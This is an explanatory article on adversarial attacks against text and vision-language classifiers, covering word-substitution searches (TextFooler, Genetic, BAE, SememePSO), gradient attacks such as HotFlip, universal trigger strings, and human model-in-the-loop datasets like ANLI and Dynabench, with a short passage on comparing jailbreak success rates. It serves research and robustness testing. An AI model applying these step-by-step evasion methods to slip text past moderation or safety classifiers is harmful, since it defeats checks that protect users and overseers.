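# Human and automated adversaries: what people and search algorithms find when they try to break text and vision-language classifiers

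## What counts as breaking a classifier, and who does it?

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. In sentiment analysis, the input is a text, often a film review, and the label is "positive" or "negative". Hate speech detection labels text in the same way, with labels such as "hateful" and "not hateful". Natural language inference (NLI) takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. With each label they output a confidence, a number that measures how strong the prediction is.

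In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a written question about an image. Many VQA models are classifiers, even though a person could answer "What is the man holding?" in any words. Their designers collect common answers from the training data ("yes", "2", "umbrella") into a fixed list and train the model to score every entry. The model's answer is the entry with the highest score, so each answer is a label and a wrong answer is an ordinary misclassification. If a model writes its answers freely, somebody has to decide whether "a parasol" counts as "umbrella" before counting the errors.

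A classifier that does well on ordinary test data can still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input that the model gets wrong but a person gets right, and that someone made or chose to cause the error. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give a typical case in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Their sentiment model labelled a review complaining of "terrible acting, terrible plot" as negative, with 78.0% confidence. They swapped "terrible" for "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" for "regarded" and "kids" for "youngsters". The model labelled the new version positive, with 59.8% confidence, although a person would still read it as negative.

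The model under attack is the target model, and a query is one input that the adversary sends to it to see its output. The adversary may be a person, either an expert or a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks through an online marketplace). It may also be a search algorithm, which changes an input step by step until the prediction changes. A white-box adversary has the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the model's error. A black-box adversary has only the outputs. Human adversaries are almost always black-box. The algorithm that turned "terrible" into "horrific" was also black-box, since it received only labels and confidences.

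Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model then misclassifies. They normally start from inputs that the model classified correctly, so that its ordinary errors do not inflate the figure. Label preservation is the share of changed inputs to which independent readers still give the original label, which the success rate does not measure. Multiplying the two gives, roughly, the valid yield, the share of attacked inputs that are misclassified but still deserve their original label. Alzantot and colleagues report a success rate of 97% on film reviews, and when 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. The valid yield is therefore near 90%, though this is only an estimate because 92.3% is a share of responses, not of reviews. The same attack succeeded 70% of the time on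 NLI, but no readers checked those examples, so their valid yield is unknown. The substitution rate is the percentage of words that the attack replaced. It averaged 14.7% for the reviews and 23% for NLI, where the hypotheses are only about nine words long.

### Why text has no invisible edits

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network assign a different label. They found one for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on different data.

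Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of m. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the total by ε × m × n. This change grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large even though no pixel moves by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work. In their best-known demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still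 defines the phenomenon by a very small distance between two inputs that look identical.

If a change to an image is too small to see, the correct label cannot have changed, so researchers don't need to ask a person to check it.

Text offers no such guarantee. No change between "film" and "flim" is small enough for a reader to miss, and slightly changing the numbers a model uses to represent a word usually produces numbers that match no word. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) applied the gradient method for images directly to the characters of a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle. The classifier's label changed from a means of transportation to a company, as intended, but the text became an unreadable string of letters.

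Because edits to text can't be invisible, researchers instead require that they preserve the meaning. Liang and colleagues give the example of a spam message, which has to get past the filter and still deliver its advertisement. But meaning has no unit of measurement, and swapping one word can reverse a review. Samanta and Mehta (2017) point out in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* that "The movie was hilarious" is praise for a comedy and an insult to a horror film, so the same sentence can carry different labels. Limiting pixel changes is enough to ensure that an image keeps its label, but limiting the number of edits isn't enough for text, so someone has to read the result.

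### Two traditions

Search algorithms were used to attack image classifiers before text classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, a 2020 survey, credits the first text attack to Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They changed an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words, which made a sentiment model misclassify all 2,000 reviews it had trained on. They did not require the new words to make sense, and Alzantot and colleagues later called the results incoherent. Two attacks from 2017 altered the text more carefully. Liang and colleagues inserted, modified and removed phrases. In one case, inserting the single word "historic" into a description of Uganda's stock exchange changed the label from company to building. Samanta and Mehta used similar operations on film reviews, with replacements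 drawn from synonyms, typos that are real words ("god" for "good") and vocabulary typical of a film's genre. By 2018 the standard attack was a search over near-synonyms.

One motive for these attacks was defence. In adversarial training, developers also train the model on inputs altered to fool it, so that it resists similar attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut an image model's error on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Alzantot and colleagues tried it with 1,000 altered reviews but saw no benefit on new ones.

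The human tradition has different origins, in linguistics and software testing. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, trace their "Build It Break It" contest to a 2016 workshop where some panellists admitted that they could probably break any language system with very little effort. In the contest, "builders" supplied sentiment classifiers and "breakers" tried to break them. A breaker altered a sentence from a supplied set to form a minimal pair, two sentences with one targeted difference, aiming for the classifier to get one right and the other wrong. The organisers' example pairs "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", where a classifier might read "mad" as negative. Breakers could also reverse the sentiment and hope that the prediction stayed the same, a kind of failure that synonym attacks do not test for. They knew how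 the classifiers had labelled some other sentences, but had to submit their pairs without seeing the predictions for them.

Four teams attacked the sentiment systems. Each team's score was the percentage of its pairs that broke a classifier, weighted by that classifier's ordinary accuracy and averaged over six classifiers. The two teams that used linguistic strategies, such as sarcasm, comparatives and world knowledge, scored 31.17 and 28.66, while the two that relied on programs scored 19.28 and 7.48. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that people are better than algorithms at breaking classifiers.

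But people helped produce both programs' entries. One team supervised the grammar and labels of its program's output, and the other picked its 100 pairs by hand from about 150 candidates. The breakers also set their own labels, and Ettinger and colleagues later found some of these labels questionable. Some pairs differed by much more than a minimal change.

Around 2019, researchers began showing writers the target model's answer after each attempt, a method called model in the loop. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) lists datasets collected this way for question answering, NLI (Adversarial NLI) and sentiment analysis (DynaSent). The writers could generally phrase their text however they liked. Mozes and colleagues instead limited people to the word-for-word swaps that algorithms make, and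 knew of no earlier work that had done so.

### When two success rates can be compared

Suppose that people break a classifier on 50% of texts and an algorithm does so on 90%. Whether the algorithm is the better adversary depends on what the two percentages measure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. Their examples are generative systems, but the argument also applies to classifiers. An attack success rate, they argue, estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, reaches its goal. Comparing two rates makes sense if the probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). They draw a parallel with a medical trial that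 compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix.

For people and algorithms, four things have to be equal: the permitted changes, the number of tries, the feedback, and the check on labels.

Suppose a person may rewrite a review freely, while a program may only swap single words. Given "The plot was dull", the person writes "I kept checking whether my watch had stopped", and the classifier labels it positive. The program tries "tedious", "boring" and "dreary", but the label stays negative. If the person succeeds 80 times in 100 and the program 40, much of the gap may come from the rules. Much smaller differences in the rules also matter. *BAE* (2020) describes an attack that draws its replacement words from a language model. Allowing the attack to insert words as well as replace them makes it stronger, but its output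 is less natural and readers recover the original sentiment less often. Alzantot and colleagues capped changes at 20% of the words in a review and note that a looser cap would raise the success rate and lower the quality.

The number of tries can distort a result even more. Suppose each sensible edit has a 2% chance of flipping the prediction, independently of the others. A person who stops after 15 edits will succeed on 1 − 0.98^15 of the texts, or about 26%. A program that tries 300 will succeed on more than 99%, even though its edits are no better. Real edits are not independent, so the true gap would differ, but extra tries never lower the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison. One jailbreak method had a success rate of 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first figure came from the best of 392 responses per prompt and the second from a single response.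 A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 draws. A classifier normally gives the same output for the same text, so the relevant count for classifiers is the number of different edits tried. Mozes and colleagues concede that their own comparison has this weakness, since nobody can ask a person for thousands of attempts per review.

The feedback an adversary gets also affects whether an attack succeeds, but it is easier to overlook. For example, a negative review might need two word swaps to flip the label, where the first lowers the model's confidence in "negative" from 98% to 74% and the second lowers it to 41%. With the same rules and number of tries, an adversary who sees the confidence would keep the first swap and look for another, while one who sees only the label would conclude that the first swap was useless and undo it. Hints are also feedback.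 Participants in the study by Mozes and colleagues saw each word coloured by its saliency, which is how much the model's confidence changes when a placeholder replaces the word. Computing saliency takes about one query per word, or more than 200 for a film review of average length, and the study's count of human queries excludes these.

Comparisons between human and automated attacks also depend on who checks the labels. Suppose a person and a program each flip a classifier's prediction on 60 of 100 reviews. The person vouches for their own labels, while three independent readers check the program's and reject 20. The published score is 60 to 40 in the person's favour. If the same readers had checked the person's reviews and rejected 25, the program would have led 40 to 35. Independent checks may also differ in how they measure agreement. Alzantot and colleagues count the share of individual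 responses that match the original label, whereas *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) takes a majority vote of three workers on each text. If two out of three readers agree with the original label on every text, preservation is 67% by the first method and 100% by the second.

Even when the same readers judge both sides by the same method, the comparison can be unfair, because the readers may err differently on each side. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, and the true attack success probability is 0.5 for both. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.60. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, and the measured rate is 0.46. Something similar could happen with altered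 reviews, for instance if readers forgive a clumsy phrase in a text that otherwise sounds human but mark down the same phrase in one that sounds machine-written.

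## How do search algorithms break a text classifier?

The many named attacks on text classifiers are built from a few distinct parts. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 of them in one software library, each from four components: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopted and extended this scheme.

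The goal function determines whether an attempt has succeeded and scores how close it came. Most of the 16 attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. If the classifier has only two labels, there is only one wrong label, so the two goals are the same.

The transformation generates possible changes to the text, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym or dropping a letter. Constraints then filter these changes. A typical set limits the share of words that may change, requires each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one, and rejects any text whose meaning has changed too much, as measured by a separate neural network.

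The search method determines which of the surviving changes to try and which to keep. Trying every combination is rarely possible. A sentence with ten replaceable words and four substitutes for each has 5^10 versions, nearly ten million. A greedy search changes one word at a time, keeps the best result and never undoes an earlier change. A beam search keeps several partly changed versions at each step. A population search, such as a genetic algorithm, keeps dozens of versions and uses the better ones to produce the next round.

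An attack's success rate can depend heavily on its constraints. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues originally had a 97% success rate on film reviews. In the TextAttack library, its success rate fell to 73%, and the share of words it replaced fell from 14.7% to 4%. Morris and colleagues expected the TextAttack version to succeed less often because it checked more strictly whether each new word fit its context, although the target model was also different.

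### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a greedy black-box attack that replaces individual words. It needs the model's confidence in each label as well as the predicted label.

The algorithm starts by ranking the words. Let F_Y(X) be the model's confidence in label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the same text with the word w deleted. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the confidence lost:

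I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, the algorithm adds the confidence that Z has gained:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With two labels, Z gains exactly what Y loses, so the extra term doubles the score without changing the ranking. The term can change the ranking when there are three labels, as in NLI.

Here is an invented review, with invented confidences throughout: "The film is slow and the ending feels forced." The model labels it negative, with a confidence of 0.91. Deleting each word in turn gives these scores:

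| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| forced | 0.44 (label flips) | 0.94 |
| slow | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| ending | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| feels | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The algorithm also deletes stop words such as "the", "is" and "and", but then removes them from the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

TextFooler begins with "forced" and uses word embeddings to look for substitutes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. TextFooler uses embeddings designed for finding synonyms, and takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word (a measure of closeness with a maximum of 1) is above 0.7. Suppose these are "strained", "contrived", "compelled" and "coercion". The part-of-speech filter removes "coercion", which is a noun.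 A second network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then turns each candidate sentence into a vector so that the algorithm can compare it with the original's. "The ending feels compelled" is not similar enough, so only "contrived" and "strained" go to the target model, which gives confidences in "negative" of 0.93 and 0.71. Neither flips the label, so the algorithm keeps "strained", which lowered the confidence more, and moves on to "slow".

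For "slow", the surviving candidates are "sluggish" (0.75), "leisurely" (0.31) and "unhurried" (0.46). The last two flip the label. When more than one candidate does so, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, even if another lowers the score further. If the encoder rates the "unhurried" sentence as more similar, the output is "The film is unhurried and the ending feels strained."

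The attack used 15 queries: one for the original sentence, nine for the deletions and five for the replacements. It changed two of the nine words, a substitution rate of 22%. Nobody has checked whether the new sentence still reads as negative, and "unhurried" could pass for mild praise.

On real data, the number of queries grows roughly in line with the length of the text. Jin and colleagues attacked several models, including BERT, a network first trained to fill in missing words and then adapted to a task such as sentiment analysis. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 60 queries for NLI hypotheses of about 8 words, 166 for film-review sentences of about 20 words, 1,134 for full reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Ranking takes one query per word, so for the full reviews TextFooler used about 900 of the queries to try replacements.

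The attack's success depends heavily on which words it replaces. When Jin and colleagues skipped the ranking and replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the film-review sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered accuracy to 6.2% and the average number of queries to 131, but the substitutes got worse. In one sentence, the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the filter was on and with "mise" when it was off.

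### Other sources of words, other searches

Genetic, the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, builds 60 versions of the text, each with one word changed. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the embedding space, rather than ranking words by importance. It then finds up to eight substitutes in that space, and a language model narrows these to the four that best fit the context. The algorithm keeps the one that most raises the target model's confidence in the wrong label.

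If the best of the 60 versions flips the prediction, the search ends. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm creates 59 others. For each one, it picks two parents at random, favoring versions that came closer to fooling the model, then takes each word at random from one parent or the other and makes one further change. This continues for up to 20 generations. Alzantot and colleagues also tried making the same kind of change greedily, without a population. This succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words, both worse than the full algorithm's results.

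At four queries per change, a genetic search that runs through every generation can use almost 5,000 queries. Many of them are repeats, since Morris and colleagues made the algorithm five times faster just by storing the results for texts it had already tried. They still tested only 100 full-length film reviews per attack, because Genetic and another population search, SememePSO, would have needed more than four days for 1,000. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) adapts the genetic method to distort the explanations of a model's predictions. Even with only 10 versions and 10 generations, it took about 250% more time per text than a greedy search. Researchers still use the approach, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) also evolves a population of altered texts.

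*BAE* keeps TextFooler's deletion ranking and greedy search, but it finds replacements by masking the chosen word and having BERT, used as a language model, predict what could fill the gap. It can also insert a new word by placing the mask beside an existing one. BERT's predictions take account of context, which an embedding space ignores. In "The restaurant service was poor", a neighbour of "poor" might be "broke", while a language model is more likely to predict "terrible". But a word that fits the context can still have the wrong meaning. For example, BERT may predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore filters its 50 candidates by sentence similarity and, for replacements, by part of speech.

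The language model runs on the attacker's own computer, so generating suggestions requires no queries to the target. The remaining steps resemble TextFooler's, and the query count should be of the same order. The attack can be weaker when the target is also built on BERT. Replacement alone left such a model with 44.05% accuracy on film-review sentences, while TextFooler left it with 30.74%. *BAE* attributes this to the parameters that the two networks initially shared, since words that one BERT rates as likely may not affect another's output very much.

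SememePSO, from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changes both where substitute words come from and how the attack searches through them. It uses HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes. This gives 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, compared with three or four from a thesaurus or from an embedding space with a language-model filter. For "pie", the thesaurus WordNet had no synonyms, while HowNet supplied more than 60 words, including "cake", "pizza" and "popcorn". Such a swap doesn't change the sentiment of most reviews, but it could easily change the correct label in NLI.

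The search method is particle swarm optimisation, the "PSO" in the name. Each of 60 "particles" is a version of the text, and its score is the target model's confidence in the wrong label. The algorithm records each particle's best version so far and the best version overall. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version, then from the overall best, and may also receive a random swap. The settings favour a particle's own best version in the first rounds and the overall best in the last rounds, so the swarm spreads out before it converges. The probability of a random swap is 1 − 2E/D, where E is the number of words already changed and D is the length of the text, and it stays at zero once half the words have changed. The algorithm scores about 1,200 versions over 20 rounds.

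The same paper measures the effect of each innovation on film-review sentences. Against an older recurrent network, a greedy search with WordNet synonyms succeeded 73.3% of the time. Switching to sememes, which supply more words, raised this to 87.7%, and replacing the greedy search with the swarm raised it to 93.8%. Against BERT, the figures were 64.6%, 74.8% and 91.2%. Sememes helped more against the older network and the swarm helped more against BERT, perhaps because BERT is harder to fool with a few independently chosen swaps.

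*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* compared these same four attacks with human-written examples. The study used the TextAttack versions, restricted BAE to replacements and ran a faster variant of Genetic. It found that some of the attacks needed thousands of queries.

### Using the gradient

A white-box adversary can estimate the effect of a change without trying it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, first did this with single characters. They represent each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for that character. Changing "d" to "P" turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. The gradient gives the slope of J, the model's error, with respect to each of these numbers, so the estimated effect of swapping character a for character b is

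∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for every character at every position. Without them, an adversary would have to test each swap separately. Finding the best single change to a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet would then take nearly 14,000 queries.

This is a first-order estimate, so it treats the error as a straight line starting from the current text. Replacing a whole character is a large step along that line, so the estimate can be wrong. HotFlip recalculates the slopes after each change and uses a beam search to find swaps that work well together. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the model on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required a confidence of at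 least 0.9 in the wrong label.

Replacing whole words proved much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they excluded stop words. Under these rules, they found adversarial examples with one or two swaps for 41 sentences, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. Access to the gradient greatly reduces the computation a search needs, but the constraints still limit which swaps it can use.

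*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used the same estimate to find a short string of words that causes errors on many different inputs. To make positive reviews look negative, the search places "the the the" in front of each review in a batch of positive reviews and averages the gradient over the batch. It then replaces each word of the string with one that should raise the model's confidence in "negative", and repeats the process on further batches. The researchers banned sentiment words because the search could otherwise have returned words that are openly negative.

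The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers are easier to notice but work better. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with one trigger word and 13% with ten. The search requires full access to a model, but anyone can then use the trigger without that access by pasting the same words in front of a new text.

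Triggers can also transfer to other models. For natural language inference, a search using two models selected "nobody" as a word to add before the hypothesis. On pairs whose correct label was entailment, adding it reduced the accuracy of a third model, which the search had not used, from 90.88% to 0.50%. Wallace and colleagues connect such triggers with known biases in the training data, where certain words tend to appear with certain labels. But "nobody" is also a negation, so a reader might reasonably see a contradiction in some of the altered pairs, and some of the drop may not be model error.

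Nonsense triggers are easy to spot, so some later attacks try to make them readable. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that fool classifiers and look natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has a similar aim. It uses "zoning tapping fiennes" as the example to improve on and notes that simple rules can detect such strings.

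### Changing phrases and sentences

Other attacks alter the structure of a text or add to it. Iyyer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to paraphrase a sentence into a chosen syntactic form. For example, "The ending disappointed me" might become "What disappointed me was the ending". According to *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), this method does not optimise its paraphrases to fool the target model. It produces varied paraphrases, and some may happen to cause errors.

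Jia and Liang (2017) attacked reading comprehension systems by adding distracting sentences to a text while leaving the original wording intact. The idea also suits a classifier. A scathing review could end with "The cinema next door was showing a delightful comedy", which might pull the prediction towards positive without changing the reviewer's opinion. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* argues that attacks on whole sentences usually produce texts very different from the original, with no guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

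AdvExpander makes a smaller change by inserting modifiers. It parses the sentence and uses handwritten rules to find phrases that can take an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, an appositive (a noun phrase that renames another, as in "my brother, a dentist") or a clause. A generator trained on a large collection of text supplies the wording. The algorithm tries insertions to find the most vulnerable phrases, then runs a beam search over them. If several altered texts fool the classifier, it returns the one that a separate language model scores as most fluent.

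A paraphrase detection classifier predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. In one example, the target model correctly matched two questions about vehicle accessories "that most people don't know about". AdvExpander then changed "most people" to "most people whom I interviewed" in both questions, and the model classified them as not matching. For matching pairs, AdvExpander follows a rule of adding the same modifier to both questions, which is intended to keep the correct label the same.

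Shao and colleagues also attacked two models that had certified robustness to word substitution. This is a mathematical guarantee that, for a given input, no combination of swaps from a specified list will change the prediction. AdvExpander pushed the accuracy of both models below chance by inserting phrases. This did not violate the guarantee, which covered only word swaps.

### Failures outside the search

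A search algorithm can find only the failures that its transformations can produce and its constraints allow. *BAE* measured the effect of letting an attack insert words as well as replace them. Against BERT, 24.3% of film-review sentences were ones where the attack succeeded when it could either replace a word or insert one beside it, but failed when it could only replace words. For an older recurrent network, the figure was 15.1%.

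A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. The model may withstand every permitted change, but a greedy search may have selected the wrong word early on, or a filter may have rejected the swap that would have worked. All 16 attacks in the TextAttack library also leave stop words alone, so none tests what happens when someone replaces "when" or "none", even though a small word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

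The goal function also excludes some classifier errors, because the classification attacks described here count a success only when the prediction changes. They miss cases where an edit reverses the sentiment but the prediction wrongly stays the same, which breakers in the "Build It Break It" contest could look for. If an edit turns "I loved this film" into "I wanted to love this film" and the classifier still predicts "positive", the algorithm records a failed attack and keeps searching.

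## How do people break a text classifier?

Researchers who collect human attacks with a model in the loop mostly follow the same procedure. The writer receives a prompt, which may be a passage to write about, a sentence to edit or just a label that the text should fit. The writer submits an attempt, and the target model returns its answer, often with its confidence in each label. The writer can keep trying, up to a limit, until the model gives a different label from the one intended. When it does, other people check whether the intended label was right. Writers usually earn a fixed payment, plus a bonus if the checkers agree with them.

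*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this procedure to build the ANLI dataset. Crowdworkers received a premise and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit both. In one example, the premise was that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the target label was contradiction. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment, so the worker could stop after giving a reason for the example. One checker then chose contradiction and another chose neutral, so a third checked the example and confirmed the writer's label of contradiction.

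If two checkers had agreed on a different label, the researchers would have replaced the writer's label with that one and could have used the example only as training data. If nobody had agreed, they would have discarded the example.

### Claimed and verified errors

The claimed error rate is the share of examples on which the model's label differs from the writer's. The verified error rate counts only the mismatches where the checkers agree with the writer. Suppose people write 100 hypotheses, the model's label differs from the writer's on 20, and the checkers confirm the writer's label on 12 of these. The claimed rate is 20% and the verified rate is 12%. In the other eight cases, the writer may have chosen the wrong label, or the text may be ambiguous.

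These two rates resemble an algorithm's success rate and valid yield, but their denominator is every attempt people wrote, including failed ones, rather than the number of texts they attacked.

Across ANLI, writers claimed an error on 18.54% of attempts, and 9.52% of attempts produced a verified error. At those rates, a writer who made up to ten independent attempts per task, stopping at the first claimed error, would end 87% of tasks with a claimed error and about 45% with a verified one.

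### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues collected the data in three rounds, each against a stronger model. The first was BERT, trained on two older NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. For the second round, they switched to RoBERTa, a more powerful network of the same kind, and added the first round's examples and a fact-checking dataset to the training data. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For the third round, they also trained the copies on the second round's examples.

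| Round | Target model | Examples | Claimed error rate | Verified error rate | Average tries per verified error | Average time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18,946 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 47,460 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 102,859 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| All | | 169,265 | 18.54% | 9.52% | 5.7 | 283 seconds |

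The verified rate fell by more than half between the first two rounds. Training on the first round's examples may explain part of this, but the researchers had also changed the network and raised the limit from five tries to ten. A higher limit can lower the rate by itself, because writers make more tries on premises where the model is hard to fool.

The verified rate rose slightly in the third round, when the premises came from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia. But on Wikipedia premises alone, it fell further, to 6.92%, and the average number of tries rose to 7.4.

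Claimed model errors that checkers did not confirm declined much more slowly than real errors. They made up 11.4% of all examples in the first round, 8.5% in the second and 8.9% in the third, while the share of claimed errors that checkers confirmed fell from 62% to 49%. This would happen if writers mislabeled texts at a fairly steady rate while the model improved. Even a perfect model would then have a claimed error rate above zero, so the claimed rate becomes less informative as models get stronger.

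### How models score on it

ANLI's test sets contain only verified errors, so the first target model scores 0% on its own round, while guessing would score about 33%. In the original results, the XLNet model had the best score on the third round, 48.3%, after training on all three rounds. RoBERTa scored 44.4% with the same training, although it classified more than 90% of ordinary examples from SNLI and MNLI correctly.

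Language models that had no special training for the task initially did worse. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best score on the third round, while smaller versions stayed at chance. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested base models with up to 405 billion parameters, and none exceeded 70%. Base models have not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Nearly all ANLI examples shared some wording with the models' training data, probably because the premises come from public sources, but the researchers found no convincing sign that this raised the scores.

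More recently, *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized open models on the third round. With no examples in the prompt, their macro-F1 scores ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. The best score with examples was 66.84, from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three labels and can differ from plain accuracy, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the 2024 figure. Small models are also a poor guide to how the leading systems of 2026 would score.

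People might still be able to fool a model that scores high on ANLI. The dataset's writers aimed their hypotheses at weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa, and someone trying to fool a newer model would look for different weaknesses.

### Dynabench

Each early project built its own interface and rules. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, an open-source website, to standardise the procedure. It launched with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Writers see the model's confidence in each label and can open an "inspect model" view that shows how much each word contributed to the prediction. They can also explain why their label is correct and why the model might have failed. Other people check the examples that fool the model. Researchers can recruit volunteers through the site or send paid workers to it from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's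 crowdwork marketplace. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) later extended the platform with *Dynatask*, which lets researchers set up a new task by writing a short configuration file.

Verification makes this kind of data expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They expect the cost to rise as models improve and more attempts fail, but argue that a harder dataset may stay useful for longer.

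The platform also adopted the verified error rate as a standard measure of how easily people can fool a model. The first published rates were 33.24% for NLI, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing rates across tasks, because the interfaces and target models differ.

Two of these figures also conflict with other reports. Dynabench's NLI collection consisted of ANLI's three rounds and about 1,000 examples from a fourth. Even if every fourth-round example had fooled the model, the combined rate would be only about 10%. For sentiment, Dynabench lists 19,975 examples and a success rate of 35%. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports exactly the same number of human-written examples but a success rate of about 19%. Kiela and colleagues do not explain either difference, so the platform may have calculated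 its rates differently.

### What shapes the writing

Potts and colleagues tested whether people write better attacks from scratch or by editing existing text. Their target model labelled sentences as positive, negative or neutral. In one condition, workers wrote their own sentences, and in the other, they received a sentence from a Yelp review and could change it as much as they liked. Some made light edits and others rewrote almost everything, but hardly anyone ignored the sentence completely.

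The edited sentences were longer, used a wider vocabulary and looked more like sentences from real reviews than those written from scratch, so the researchers stopped having people write from scratch after a small pilot. They judged the two conditions by the style and variety of the sentences, not by how often the sentences fooled the model.

Giving people an existing text to change also makes their task more like an algorithm's. ANLI combines a fixed premise with a freely written hypothesis. The word-substitution experiment by Mozes and colleagues is much stricter, since people can only swap words.

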